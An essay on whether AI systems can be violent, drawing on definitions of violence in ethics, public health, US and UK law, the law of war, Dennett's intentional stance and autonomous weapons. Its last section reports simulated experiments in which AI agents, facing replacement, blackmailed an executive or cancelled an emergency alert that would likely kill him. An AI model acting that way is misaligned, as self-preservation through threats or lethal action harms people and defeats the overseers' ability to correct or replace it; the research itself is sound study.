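# Can AI systems be violent? The debate and the use of the word in discussions of model harms

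## What violence means in ethics, public health and law

In its plainest sense, violence is the use of physical force to hurt someone. Philosophers, public health bodies and courts have all found this definition too simple for their purposes and have changed it in different ways. These differences matter to the debate about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can itself be violent, because some of the disagreement is more about what the word means than about AI systems.

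Three cases show why it can be hard to decide what counts as violence and who committed it. In the first, a man punches a stranger outside a bar. This is violence, and it is obvious who did it. In the second, a chatbot answers someone's questions about how to attack a crowd, and that person later attacks one. The attack is violence, but it is unclear whether the chatbot's advice is part of it or just something the attacker used. In the third, an automated system at a welfare office wrongly stops a woman's disability benefit, and she goes without food and medicine. This may do more lasting damage than the punch, but nobody touched her and perhaps nobody at the office knows her name, so it is unclear whether it is violence and, if so, who committed it.

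### The public health definition

The World Health Organization (WHO) defines violence as "the intentional use of physical force or power", and it includes threats to use them. The target may be someone else, a whole group or the person who commits the act. The act must cause, or be very likely to cause, injury, death, psychological harm, maldevelopment (damage to how a person grows and develops) or deprivation. WHO adopted this definition in 1996, the year its governing assembly declared violence a leading public health problem, and made it widely known through its *World report on violence and health* (2002).

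In *Violence a global public health problem*, a version of the report's introduction, Dahlberg and Krug (2006) explain why most of those words are there. The definition requires intent to commit the act, but not intent to cause the harm. A parent who shakes a crying baby to quieten it and causes brain damage has therefore been violent, even though they meant only to shake the baby. Most road injuries and burns are excluded because they are accidents. The word "power" extends the definition to threats, intimidation and neglect, so a carer can be violent without using physical force. Psychological harm and deprivation are included because much abuse, especially of women, children and old people, does lasting damage without leaving a wound.

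The definition covers a wide range of means and effects but requires intention. The stopped benefit involves deprivation and an office's power over a claimant, but no intention if the system simply made a mistake. The chatbot is harder to classify because the definition leaves open what sort of thing can intend an act. Dahlberg and Krug's accompanying typology does not leave this open. It sorts violence by whether it is committed by oneself, by another individual or small group, or by a larger group such as a state or militia, all of which are people or bodies made up of people.

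The wording varies even within the United Nations. PreventionWeb's *Violence*, an entry on a UN site about disaster risk, defines violence as forceful behaviour intended to cause harm. It still counts psychological harm and deprivation as effects. But read strictly, the definition excludes the case of the shaken baby, because the parent intended no harm.

### Violence without a violent person

The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung had already gone much further and dropped intention from the definition altogether. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), he wanted to define peace, which he took to be the absence of violence. If violence were only intentionally inflicted bodily harm, a society in which the poor die decades early without anyone attacking them would count as peaceful. On this narrow concept, he complained, "too little is rejected when peace is held up as an ideal."

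Galtung instead defines violence as whatever causes, or keeps open, the gap between what people could achieve in body and mind and what they do achieve. The gap counts as violence only if it is avoidable. A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was probably not violence, since nobody could have prevented it, but the same death today is, because the medicine is available. Similarly, a life expectancy of thirty was no sign of violence in the Stone Age but would be one now. More harms count as violence as knowledge and resources grow, and Galtung accepted that deaths from earthquakes would count too once people learned how to avoid them.

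Johan Galtung called violence personal or direct when someone commits it, and structural when avoidable harm is built into social arrangements and no single person inflicts it. In his best-known example, a husband who beats his wife commits personal violence, but when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance, the violence is structural. Under his definition, avoidable starvation is violence whether it is caused by an army besieging a city or by the organisation of the world economy.

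Galtung knew that Judaeo-Christian ethics and Roman law both tie guilt to intention, while his definition of violence is based only on consequences. He thought that an ethics aimed only at intended violence would mean "catching the small fry and letting the big fish loose", though he did not want people to ignore intended violence either. He also avoided the word "exploitation", partly because people who use it are tempted to accuse someone, often without grounds, of having intended a structural harm. In the welfare case, the loss of the benefit is violence in his sense if it was avoidable, whether or not the software is an agent, but calling it violence does not establish who is to blame.

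Galtung admitted that his definition of violence has a weakness, because someone has to decide what people could have achieved. There is rough agreement about this for the body. For the mind, he suggested asking whether nearly everyone values the thing in question. By that test, avoidable illiteracy counts as violence, but having fewer Christians than there could have been does not. He called the test "by no means satisfactory".

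### Narrow and broad definitions

Since then, the dispute has been between narrow and broad definitions. Narrow definitions limit violence to the intentional use of physical force to injure. Broad definitions also include serious harm done without physical force, without intention, or by institutions. The WHO definition includes harm done without physical force but still requires intention, while Galtung's requires neither force nor intention and also covers harm done by institutions.

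Defenders of the concept of structural violence most need to answer the philosopher C. A. J. Coady. In the encyclopedia entry *Violence*, Coady (1998) objects that wide definitions cover too much and build too much condemnation into the word. People need to be able to ask whether violence is ever permissible, for instance in self-defence, and they cannot ask this if the word already means something wrong. For the same reason, Coady rejects definitions of violence as the illegitimate use of force. Under such a definition, a lawful police shooting would not be violence, and the hard question of whether violence was permissible in that case would disappear "by definitional fiat".

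A broad definition of violence can include too much. If violence is any violation of a person's rights, then a landlord who wrongly keeps a deposit is violent, and the word no longer distinguishes violence from other wrongs. In *The concept of violence in international theory*, Finlay defends the narrow concept, arguing that without it people would lose their grounds for treating violence as distinct from other ways of harming and as especially hard to justify.

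*Structural Violence*, a reply to Coady's 2008 book *Morality and Political Violence*, argues that a careful reading of Galtung undercuts all of Coady's criticisms. The narrow definition also has problems. It seems to exclude poisoning, which need not involve force in any ordinary sense, and to include surgery, which involves deliberate cutting but is not violent. Adding that violence must be unwanted or must aim at injury would exclude surgery, but it would make the definition less simple. In *Three questions about violence* (2022), the political philosopher Vittorio Bufacchi argues that violence is an experience as well as an act, that the study of it should put victims and survivors first, and that the idea of violence as a violation of someone's integrity or wholeness deserves scrutiny.

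Starting from the victim makes it much easier to see the stopped benefit as violence. But the victim's suffering can't be enough to make something violence. The woman would be just as hungry if a flood had destroyed the office's records, and hardly anyone would call the flood violent in the relevant sense. The origin of the harm must also matter, and people disagree about how. Their disagreement may be less about facts than it seems. Galtung himself offered "social injustice" as another name for structural violence, and a defender of the narrow definition could accept every injustice he described without calling it violence.

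### "Crimes of violence" in US law

Courts have to settle what counts as violence because prison terms and deportations depend on it. Several US federal statutes attach heavier consequences to a "crime of violence" or a "violent felony", and they define these terms in nearly the same words. An offence counts if its legal definition requires the use, attempted use or threatened use of physical force against another person. Some versions include force against property. Judges applying that clause look at what the offence requires in general, not at what the defendant did. None of the leading cases involves AI, and they settle only what the statutes mean, but they contain some of the most careful work on what counts as using force against someone.

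Much of the law on violence concerns mens rea, the state of mind that a crime requires. SCOTUSblog, which covers the Supreme Court, describes the four usual levels. Someone who acts with purpose wants the result, and someone who acts with knowledge knows it will follow. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A negligent person fails to notice such a risk but should have.

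In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a Florida conviction for driving drunk and causing injury was not a crime of violence. The government had deported Josue Leocal, a Haitian citizen living lawfully in Florida, on the ground that it was, after he drove drunk and injured two people. The Florida offence required no proof of any state of mind, and the Court reasoned that to "use" force against a person is to employ it actively. By this definition, someone who stumbles and falls into a man, rather than pushing him, does not use force against him, however hard he lands.

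That left recklessness open. In *Borden v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) ruled by five votes to four that a reckless offence is not a "violent felony" under the statute on armed career criminals. Four of the five justices in the majority based this on the word "against", which in their view requires the perpetrator to direct the force at another person. In his dissent, Kavanaugh (2021) described a driver who speeds through a neighbourhood at 80 miles an hour and hits and paralyses a child. The driver did not want to hit anyone, but he knew the danger and went ahead. Kavanaugh thought recklessness differed from knowledge only in degree, and found it baffling to say that no force had been used against the child.

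Four years later, in *Delligatti v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a person can use physical force by failing to act. Salvatore Delligatti, an associate of a New York Mafia family, had recruited gang members to kill a man and given them a loaded revolver, but the killing never happened. He argued that murder is not a crime of violence because under New York law a person can commit it by omission, and so without force, as when a parent deliberately withholds food from a child. Seven justices rejected this, holding that anyone who knowingly or intentionally causes injury or death uses physical force, whether by acting or by failing to act. They reasoned that a mother who wants her child dead and lets him drink bleach uses the bleach, much as a car owner can use the rain to wash a car by leaving it in the street.

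In dissent, Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Jackson, gave the example of a lifeguard who sees an enemy drowning and stays in his chair. The lifeguard is wicked and may well be a criminal, but he has used no force, and the dissenters argued that a crime of violence requires a violent physical act. Many people will feel that Gorsuch's reading fits ordinary speech but that the majority reached the more sensible result.

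Under the three rulings, whether a crime counts as violent depends more on the offender's state of mind than on how the harm is caused. A parent who starves a child on purpose commits a crime of violence without striking a blow, while Kavanaugh's speeding driver does not commit a violent felony. In the welfare case, the stopped benefit falls outside the category because nobody with a legal duty to the woman meant her to suffer or knew that she would. The absence of a blow would not exclude it by itself. For the chatbot, the closer legal idea is accomplice liability, which is criminal responsibility for helping or encouraging someone else's crime. This is the issue in the dispute over ChatGPT and the 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

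### Harm and violence

Writers on AI more often speak of harm, a safer-sounding word but not a much clearer one. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, found that the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm never define harm. Those that do usually follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined harm as a setback to an interest, which leaves a person worse off in something they have a stake in than they would otherwise have been.

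Feinberg also distinguished harming people from wronging them, which means treating them unjustly. Diberardino and colleagues think the literature on AI has mostly overlooked this distinction. A victim who fights back may seriously harm an attacker without wronging him. An earthquake can harm people but cannot wrong them, though a builder who ignored the safety rules can. Similarly, if a company has good reasons for a layoff and an automated system selects an employee on those grounds, the employee may lose a great deal without anyone having acted unjustly.

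Violence is a third idea, distinct from both of these. All the definitions above tie it to harm, or to a threat or likelihood of harm, but much harm is not violence under any of them. Showing that an AI system harmed someone is therefore not enough to show that it was violent. A narrow definition also requires force and an intention to injure, WHO's requires an intentional use of force or power, and Galtung's requires only that the harm was avoidable. The artist and researcher Mimi Onuoha takes a similar approach to Galtung's, using "algorithmic violence" for violence that an automated decision system inflicts by keeping people from meeting their basic needs. Strahovnik (2024), however, prefers plainer words such as "bias" and "discrimination" in *Algoritemsko nasilje*.

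The further premise gets harder to judge when software can act as well as produce text. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or running code. An agent could stop the woman's benefit itself, rather than advise a clerk to stop it as a chatbot might. Whether that makes the agent violent or only a more capable instrument depends on how one answers three questions: who does the violence, by what means, and with what effect on the victim.

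## The view that only people can be violent

The simplest answer to the question of who does the violence is that some person always does. On this view an AI system belongs with guns, vans and kitchen knives: people do terrible things with them, but nobody thinks that the van itself was violent. The argument has three steps:

1. Violence is something that an agent does, and the agent must intend harm or at least foresee it.
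2. Present AI systems have no intentions of the required kind.
3. So an AI system is an instrument, and any violence belongs to whoever built, deployed or used it.

The conclusion goes slightly further than the premises, which imply that an AI system is not violent but not that someone else is. Suppose a delivery robot breaks a child's foot and nobody intended or foresaw anything like it. By the argument's own standard, this was an accident and no violence took place. "Any violence" therefore has to mean "any violence there is", which allows for cases where there is none.

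### Why violence seems to need an agent

A roof tile blown down by the wind may break the same bone in a passer-by as a tile that someone throws at him. But only the man hit by the thrown tile can sensibly ask the thrower why, demand an apology, and worry that the thrower will try again. People respond to the two cases so differently that if "violence" covered both, they would soon need another word for the thrown tile.

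The premise includes foresight because requiring intention would be too narrow. A bomber who wants only to destroy a building, but knows that the night guard will die in it, has surely been violent towards the guard. The WHO definition is looser, since it requires only that the act be intentional. Anyone who follows Galtung will reject the premise outright, whatever they think about AI.

### Why AI systems seem to lack intentions

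Three scholars of criminal law, Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), defend this view of AI systems in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* by asking what makes something a person. For John Locke, a person is conscious of their own past and so can recognize past actions as their own. For Immanuel Kant, a person knows through their conscience that they could have refrained from each of their acts. Gless and colleagues conclude that a robot meets neither standard. It can learn and make decisions that nobody predicted, but it has no conscience and no idea of itself as something with a past and a future.

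They also distinguish two senses of "act". In a thin sense, an act is any physical movement that another agent has not conclusively determined. A self-driving car that goes through a junction because it has calculated that it has right of way may well act in this sense. In a thick sense, acting includes setting one's own goals, which the car does not do, since it works out how to reach a destination that someone else chose.

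The fact that a system gets its goals from someone else does not by itself show that it cannot be violent, since a hired killer also gets his goal from someone else and is still violent. The natural reply is that the killer could have refused but made the goal his own, which brings the argument back to Kant. The argument then depends on whether the system can accept or reject a goal because of what pursuing it would do to someone.

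Gless and colleagues limited their claims to the robots of 2016 and expected that later machines might give reason to revisit those claims. A chatbot can now explain why an attack would be wrong and discuss its own earlier answers. Defenders of the view can therefore no longer rely on machines being unable to talk about morality. They have to argue that a system can produce the sentence "I meant to hurt him" without having meant anything. This may well be right, but it is much harder to show than that a 2016 car had no moral views.

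### The person behind the machine

The instrument view works best when someone deliberately uses an AI system to hurt people. Gless and colleagues hold that a programmer who knowingly sets up a robot to injure someone commits the crime herself, and that the robot is her tool, however intelligent it is.

Carelessness is a harder case. In an example from Gless and colleagues, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked up the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, apparently taking it for dust. They reject the argument that the makers are not responsible because the machine acted on its own. A zoo manager who lets a tiger out cannot plead that tigers are uncontrollable, since that is why he should have kept the cage shut. But they also don't want makers to be liable for everything just because they knew a learning machine might do anything. They would limit liability so that a producer who tests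 a robot thoroughly, monitors it and responds at once to reports of harm has done enough.

A producer who fails in these duties may be a criminal without having been violent. If violence requires intention or foresight, a manufacturer who simply overlooked a danger does not meet the definition, just as negligent offences fall outside the American category of violent crimes. The human whom prosecutors charge may also not be the only one at fault. After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car, US investigators found failings by both the safety driver and Uber, which had programmed the system. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent manslaughter, as Bo notes in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*

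### Why criminal law requires a guilty mind

Serious crimes generally require a guilty mind (mens rea), and a court needs a defendant whom the law recognises as a person. Gless and colleagues explain why using German law, which they chose as a hard test because its ideas about guilt are unusually strict. German courts treat it as a constitutional principle that punishment requires blame. In 1952 the Federal Court of Justice explained that the state may blame adults for breaking the law because they can choose right over wrong. A machine that only carries out its programming cannot make that choice.

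Some German theorists give punishment a more practical purpose, which is to restore the community's trust in a rule after a crime has put its validity in doubt. Gless and colleagues argue that even on this account, where the offender's state of mind may seem to matter less, only someone who can take part in an argument about rules can challenge one. A car that runs a red light because of a faulty sensor, for example, has not challenged the rule that people should stop.

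### Jonathan Hall on chatbots and terrorism

The barrister Jonathan Hall KC applied similar reasoning to chatbots while he was the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. In a 2024 newspaper article reported by The Independent, he wrote that "only human beings can commit terrorism offences". When AI generates words or images, he wrote in his annual report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025), "the computer is not in the dock", and criminal law depends on finding a responsible human.

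Hall describes a "closed loop", in which one person talks to a chatbot and nobody else sees the conversation. The user commits no offence by urging the chatbot to support terrorism, because the law does not treat a chatbot as someone whom a person can encourage, and the chatbot commits none by urging the user on, because it is not human. Terrorism law does not restrict the conversation unless the user starts preparing an attack or obtains instructions for one.

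This also protects whoever built the chatbot. English law punishes people who encourage or assist a crime, but in the closed loop there is no terrorism offence to assist. In Hall's analysis, someone could design a chatbot specifically to radicalise lonely people without committing a terrorism offence. The law does already cover a developer who builds a model intending others to use it to plan attacks. Hall had not heard of anyone designing chatbots for terrorist radicalisation, but he thought Parliament should consider a new offence of making or supplying a program designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. He based the idea on the existing law on hacking tools, under which prosecutors need not link the maker to any particular user.

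Hall was describing who can commit an offence, and many terrorism offences consist only of publishing or possessing material. His statements are strong evidence of how UK law assigns responsibility but weaker evidence of what violence is, because Parliament could change the law without changing anything about chatbots.

### Changes to UK law since Hall's report

In *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (2025), the Home Office accepted that terrorism law is difficult to use against AI developers and agreed to consider Hall's recommendation as part of its wider plans for AI legislation. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (March 2026) proposed giving ministers the power to bring unregulated chatbots under the Online Safety Act, which places duties on the companies that run online services.

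That month the House of Lords voted by 203 to 148 to go further and make it a crime to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or gives advice on it, as de Wolfe reported in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, objected that the offence would criminalise people "without requiring intent or knowledge". Both sides assumed that the defendant would be a supplier, but they disagreed about what the supplier had to know. The Lords amendment becomes law only if the Commons agrees.

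The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. It includes an offence of developing or making available chatbots that generate "certain prohibited content", according to *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, by the law firm Clyde & Co. *Online Safety*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes new offences for individuals and companies concerning AI tools that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images. The Act also gives ministers the power over chatbots that Hanson and Levitt had proposed, but ministers still have to make the regulations. In late November 2026 the government declined to commit to a dedicated AI bill, the Society for Computers & Law reported in *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The Act puts more pressure on the people and companies behind AI systems but keeps Hall's principle that the computer is not in the dock.

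### Storms, animals, children and companies

People often use the word "violent" for things that have no intentions, or none that a court would recognise. If they are using the word literally, the argument's first premise may be false.

A violent storm is the easiest case for this view to explain. "Violent" describes the storm's strength, as it does with a cough or a shade of pink, and is figurative if taken to mean that the storm did violence to someone. A factory robot's arm can swing violently in the same sense, whether or not the robot did violence to the worker it hit.

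The law also treats storms as a different kind of cause. Gless and colleagues imagine a man who persuades someone to walk in a forest, hoping that a tree will fall and kill him, and one does. German doctrine does not attribute the death to the man, even though he wanted it. Gless and colleagues considered treating harm from robots the same way, as an ordinary risk of life, but in 2016 they thought robots were still too unusual. They expected that once self-driving cars were a normal part of traffic, operators would be held responsible only for preventable errors, and society would accept the remaining risk. A self-driving car could then kill a pedestrian without anyone having committed violence.

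Animals are a harder case for this view. A dog that attacks a postman directs force at a particular man, and the word "violent" seems to apply to it literally. If so, violence requires some aim to attack or hurt but no grasp of right and wrong, and the standards of Locke and Kant are too demanding. An AI system could then be violent without being a person, provided it had aims in roughly the way a dog does. A defender of the view can reply that a dog's aims involve fear, anger or hunger, and that a program's do not. This reply is reasonable, but it is a claim about what AI systems are like inside. The zoo manager's guilt does not support it, because the manager is to blame for the deaths whether or not the tiger was violent.

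The literal use is even clearer with small children. A four-year-old who hits his sister with a toy truck because he is angry has been violent, though no court would convict him. Gless and colleagues say that it may be necessary to restrain a dangerous child but that it makes little sense to treat the child as culpable. So someone can be violent without being a proper target of criminal blame. Hall likens generative AI to "a wicked child below the age of criminal responsibility", whose upbringing one must examine to find a guilty adult. The comparison describes the search for someone to blame well, but it is awkward for the view that only people can be violent, because a child too young to be held responsible can still be violent. Comparing AI to a van would suit that view better.

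Companies raise the opposite problem, because some legal systems punish them although they have no minds of their own. For more than a century, US federal law has held companies criminally liable for crimes their agents commit within their authority and for the company's benefit. Germany imposes only administrative fines on companies, and German critics of corporate guilt argue that a company can neither act nor understand that it has done wrong. When a company hires thugs to break up a strike, people commit literal violence, and calling the company violent is shorthand for what they did together. An AI system has no members whose intentions could count as its own.

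The example of companies shows that criminal law can apply to more than human beings when that is useful. Thomas Weigend, one of Gless's co-authors, has since examined whether to extend corporate criminal responsibility to harm caused by AI (Gless and Whalen-Bridge, *Mapping the Field*, 2024). Such an extension would make the company the offender and the AI system its instrument.

### Proposals to punish AI systems

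Some legal scholars want to go further and prosecute the AI system itself. Giannini, in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, divides the field into expansionists, moderates and skeptics. The leading expansionist, Gabriel Hallevy, proposes criminal liability for AI systems, and Giannini labels him the AI "believer". Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, whom Giannini counts as moderates, offer a general theory of punishing AI. Gless and colleagues are among the skeptics.

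Gless and colleagues are skeptics, but they suggest that a programmer could give a robot a scheme of merits and demerits for its decisions. A court might then "blame" a robot that could recognise a decision as undesirable. Their main objection is to the punishment. If a court fined a robot, its owner or a fund would have to pay. Destroying the robot might look like an execution, but it would mean nothing to a machine with no will to live. The robot also could not connect the punishment with what it had done. Engineers can retrain a system that has caused harm, perhaps with better results than prison has with people, but this is closer to repair than to punishment.

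The title of Abbott and Sarch's 2019 paper, *Punishing Artificial Intelligence: Legal Fiction or Science Fiction*, draws a distinction that matters a great deal to whether AI systems can be violent. A legislature could make AI systems punishable, as others have done with companies, without anyone believing that a system had intended harm. That legal fiction would be compatible with the view that only people can be violent. The view would be false only if a system really could mean to hurt someone, or at least understand that it was about to. Gless and colleagues do not rule out that machines will change this much, and write that it might well make sense to consider punishing robots if they one day become able to feel the effects of punishment.

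## The view that an AI system which carries out harm can be violent

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse owner tells a robot guard to keep people out and goes home for the night. A burglar climbs in through a window. The robot picks him out on its cameras, drives round to cut him off and rams him hard enough to break his leg. Almost everyone would call this violent if a human guard did it. If only people can be violent, the robot is only a tool, and the violence is either the owner's or nobody's. Yet the owner never chose to ram anyone and may not have known that the robot could.

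Defenders of a functional view judge whether conduct is violent by what a system does, not by what it experiences, if it experiences anything. They find it odd that the same conduct should stop being violent because a machine does it. They argue that people can fairly call a system's conduct violent if the system selects a target, chooses the means and injures someone without a person deciding each step.

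Each condition excludes some devices that cause harm. A landmine injures people without anyone deciding to set it off at that moment, but it goes off whether a soldier, a child or an animal steps on it, so it hardly selects a target. A guided missile steers itself, but a person chose where it should go. A factory arm that swings into a worker did not choose the worker or the movement. The guard robot roughly meets all the conditions. Real systems will meet them to different degrees, so on this view there is no sharp line between a violent system and a mere device.

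The conclusion is also fairly modest, because it concerns the robot's conduct and does not imply that the robot is guilty of anything, just as the four-year-old with the toy truck was violent but not guilty of a crime. Most of the arguments against putting robots on trial therefore don't count against it. But the child was angry and meant to hit his sister, and defenders of the functional view still have to explain how something that may feel nothing could aim at anyone.

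### Dennett's intentional stance

The best-known explanation comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do with alarm clocks. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

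Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. Nobody can predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits, and few people could from its program. But any decent player can predict that it will take an undefended queen, because it "wants" to win and "sees" that the queen is undefended. Dennett held that if attributing beliefs and desires to a system predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail, the system really does have them, in the only sense in which anything, including a person, has them.

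Someone who accepts Dennett's intentional stance can say that the guard robot was trying to stop the burglar without first settling whether it feels anything. The obvious objection is that the stance applies to too many things, since even a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is too cold. Dennett was willing to count a thermostat as a very minimal case, but saying that it wants something adds almost nothing to a description of how it works. Saying so of the robot adds a great deal, because the robot may take a route that its designers never thought of.

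A more serious objection is that a description can be useful for predicting something without being true of it. Critics will say that the robot only behaves as if it wanted to stop the burglar, and that violence requires a real desire. Dennett's answer was that nobody can say what a real desire would add. Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about whether this is a good answer, and anyone who rejects it has less reason to accept the functional argument.

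Someone who accepts Dennett's account still has to determine whether the robot was trying to hurt the burglar or only to keep him out. The two aims would lead to different behavior in other situations. If the robot would have shut a door instead of ramming him, had there been a door to shut, it was probably only guarding the building. If it would have followed him down the street, it was trying to hurt him. So one can investigate a system's aims by changing its situation and watching what it does, which is roughly how researchers now study AI agents that have caused trouble.

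### Attacks without physical force in the law of war

Lawyers have already had to decide whether an attack can be violent without an explosion. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This definition excludes propaganda and embargoes. It matters because many of the rules that protect civilians in war apply only to attacks.

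Taken literally, the definition seems to exclude computer viruses as well, since they release no physical force, but it would then also exclude poison gas, which the Protocol clearly covers. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt concluded that the test is whether an act has violent consequences, as Finlay (2018) recounts in *Just War, Cyber War, and the Concept of Violence*. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide Schmitt edited on how international law applies to cyber operations, likewise treats a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Using malware to open a dam and drown a village would therefore be an attack, but using it only to copy the dam's blueprints would not. The Manual was written by a group of experts and does not bind any state.

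This precedent supports only part of the functional argument. It shows that an act can count as violence because of its effects, even if the means are silent and the person responsible is far away. It does not show that the malware is violent, because the law of war treats the software as a weapon of the party to the conflict that launched the operation.

Finlay also thinks that a test based on consequences alone is too broad. Galtung pointed out that economic arrangements can ruin lives as thoroughly as bombs can. If terrible consequences were enough, many things would count as armed attacks and might seem to justify an armed response. Schmitt's test therefore needs another criterion to distinguish a poisoning from a bad harvest.

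### Finlay's double-intent account

Finlay solves this problem by defining violence in terms of two intentions. A violent agent intends to inflict destructive harm and chooses a technique meant to stop the victim from escaping or resisting. A spear, for example, is sharp so that it wounds, and it flies fast so that the target has no time to step aside. In another of Finlay's examples, a woman slips an undetectable poison into a friend's tea and chats with her until the cup is empty. Poisoning is hard to fit under the narrow definition, but on Finlay's account it is a perfect example of violence, because the secrecy leaves the victim no chance to save herself.

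The harm also has to be destructive. Finlay contrasts this with appropriative harm, in which the attacker gains what the victim loses. On this account, someone who smashes a car's windows and sets it on fire has been violent, since they gain only revenge, but someone who steals the car has not.

Some cyber attacks fit Finlay's account very well. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, altered the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant until they suffered serious damage, and hid itself from the security software that would otherwise have caught it. It therefore combined destructive harm with a way of leaving the target defenceless. Finlay also counts deleting or corrupting data as violence if the attacker prevents the victim from stopping it, and he compares some ransomware to armed robbery because it threatens to destroy something to extract a payment. On his account, stealing secrets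 is not violence, and flooding a website with requests so that nobody can use it usually isn't either.

Finlay's definition requires the harm to come from "human agents", so it rules out violence by an AI system. Without the word "human", the guard robot would come close to meeting the definition, because it cut the burglar off before ramming him and the description of the technique doesn't depend on who chose it.

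But Finlay has a reason for caring whose intentions they are. He wants the concept of violence to explain why a victim may use force in return, and he thinks it can because violent agents bear an especially intense responsibility for the harm. He also discusses harm that arises from many small contributions, some of them by artificial agents that may be incapable of intending or understanding anything, and thinks that those who contribute to it are liable to little or no defensive harm. This reasoning matters less when the attacker is a robot, because breaking a machine needs far less justification than injuring a person. The burglar does not need to show that the robot is morally responsible before he hits it with a crowbar. So there is little need here for the concept of violence to justify defensive force, which is one of the main uses Finlay has for it. The robot may still have been violent,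 but whether it was is less important for a theory of just war.

### Autonomous weapons

The functional argument matters most for autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes these as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After a soldier switches the weapon on, it fires when its sensors detect something that fits a stored profile. The soldier may not know whom it will hit, or when.

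Opponents of the functional view reply that the soldier knew enough. Anyone who launches such a weapon has decided to kill whatever fits the profile, and the decision is still theirs when a machine settles the details. This seems right, but it is equally true of a client who hires a killer, and the killer is still violent. The reply shows that the people who set the task are violent, but it doesn't settle whether the machine is too.

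People may treat "the machine did it" as an excuse. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, tries to avoid this while still denying that AI is a neutral instrument. He writes about the systems that Israel has reportedly used to identify and rank targets in Gaza, including Gospel and Lavender, and calls AI an "active participant" in the violence there. He means that these systems sort people into threats and acceptable losses, and that this sorting shapes what soldiers and commanders do. He also warns that automation lets a state deny that it intended civilian deaths and blame them on errors in an algorithm, which leaves responsibility spread among designers, engineers, officers and politicians, with none of them fully accountable for the result.

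Israel rejects the charge of genocide, and its military has described its systems as tools for analysts. Regardless of that dispute, Radeljić's position has a difficulty. The more of an active participant the system is, the easier it is for officials to blame it, which he wants to prevent. He can still consistently call the system a participant and hold officials responsible, since a participant need not be the only one or the one who answers for the outcome. But a system that recommends targets for people to strike is a weaker example of the functional argument than a weapon that fires by itself, because at least one person still decides to act on the recommendation, though how much that person decides depends on whether they actually check it.

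Bächle and Bareis, two scholars of autonomous weapons, make a more sweeping claim in the title of their essay, *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*. They reject the familiar idea that AI is a civilian technology with some military uses. They argue that the same general-purpose systems can be assistants, search tools, substitutes for friends or parts of a weapon, and that nobody can predict all of these uses. They also argue that machine autonomy makes it possible to split violence into steps, such as identifying, tracking and engaging an enemy, that no longer need a human.

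In the essay itself, Bächle and Bareis mostly defend the claim that AI has a "harmful and violent potential", and they accept that it can also serve medicine and education. But a potential for violence does not make something violent, since a kitchen knife has that potential too. Their point about unpredictable uses shows that AI is dangerous, but it applies equally to a chatbot that never hurts anyone, so it does not help distinguish violent systems from nonviolent ones. Their point about autonomy is more useful. If software identifies a person, follows him and fires, it becomes harder to find a moment at which someone else acted violently. That supports calling a particular weapon's conduct violent, but it gives no reason to say the same of translation software.

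### Experiments with simulated harm

Since 2025, AI developers have tested AI agents in simulated settings where they could harm people. The best-known experiment is by Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), they tested 16 models from several companies as email agents at fictional firms. Each firm gave its model a harmless business goal. The model then read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it, that the firm's new direction conflicted with its goal, or both.

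In one scenario, the emails also showed that the executive was having an affair. Without being told to, many models wrote to him and threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling the models not to endanger people or misuse personal information made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

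In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room with dangerous heat and too little oxygen, and an automatic alert had gone out for help. The model could cancel the alert, an ability it had been given for false alarms, and the scenario made clear that cancelling would probably kill him. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

Few people would hesitate to call this violent if a person had done it. Cancelling the alert resembles blocking someone's escape from a collapsing building, which Finlay counts as arguably violent. The blackmail is a less clear case. It uses a threat and no physical force, so it falls outside the narrow definition but probably within the WHO's.

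No one was actually in the server room, so no violence took place on any definition that requires a victim. The experiment is evidence about what the models might do. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the situation was contrived. Their scenarios left the models few options besides failing at their goal or doing harm, and put the incriminating information right in front of them. They knew of no such case in real use. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent in an ordinary office would do anything similar. But they do show that in some situations a model will choose a harmful means that nobody suggested to it, and sceptics might have doubted this condition of the functional argument most.

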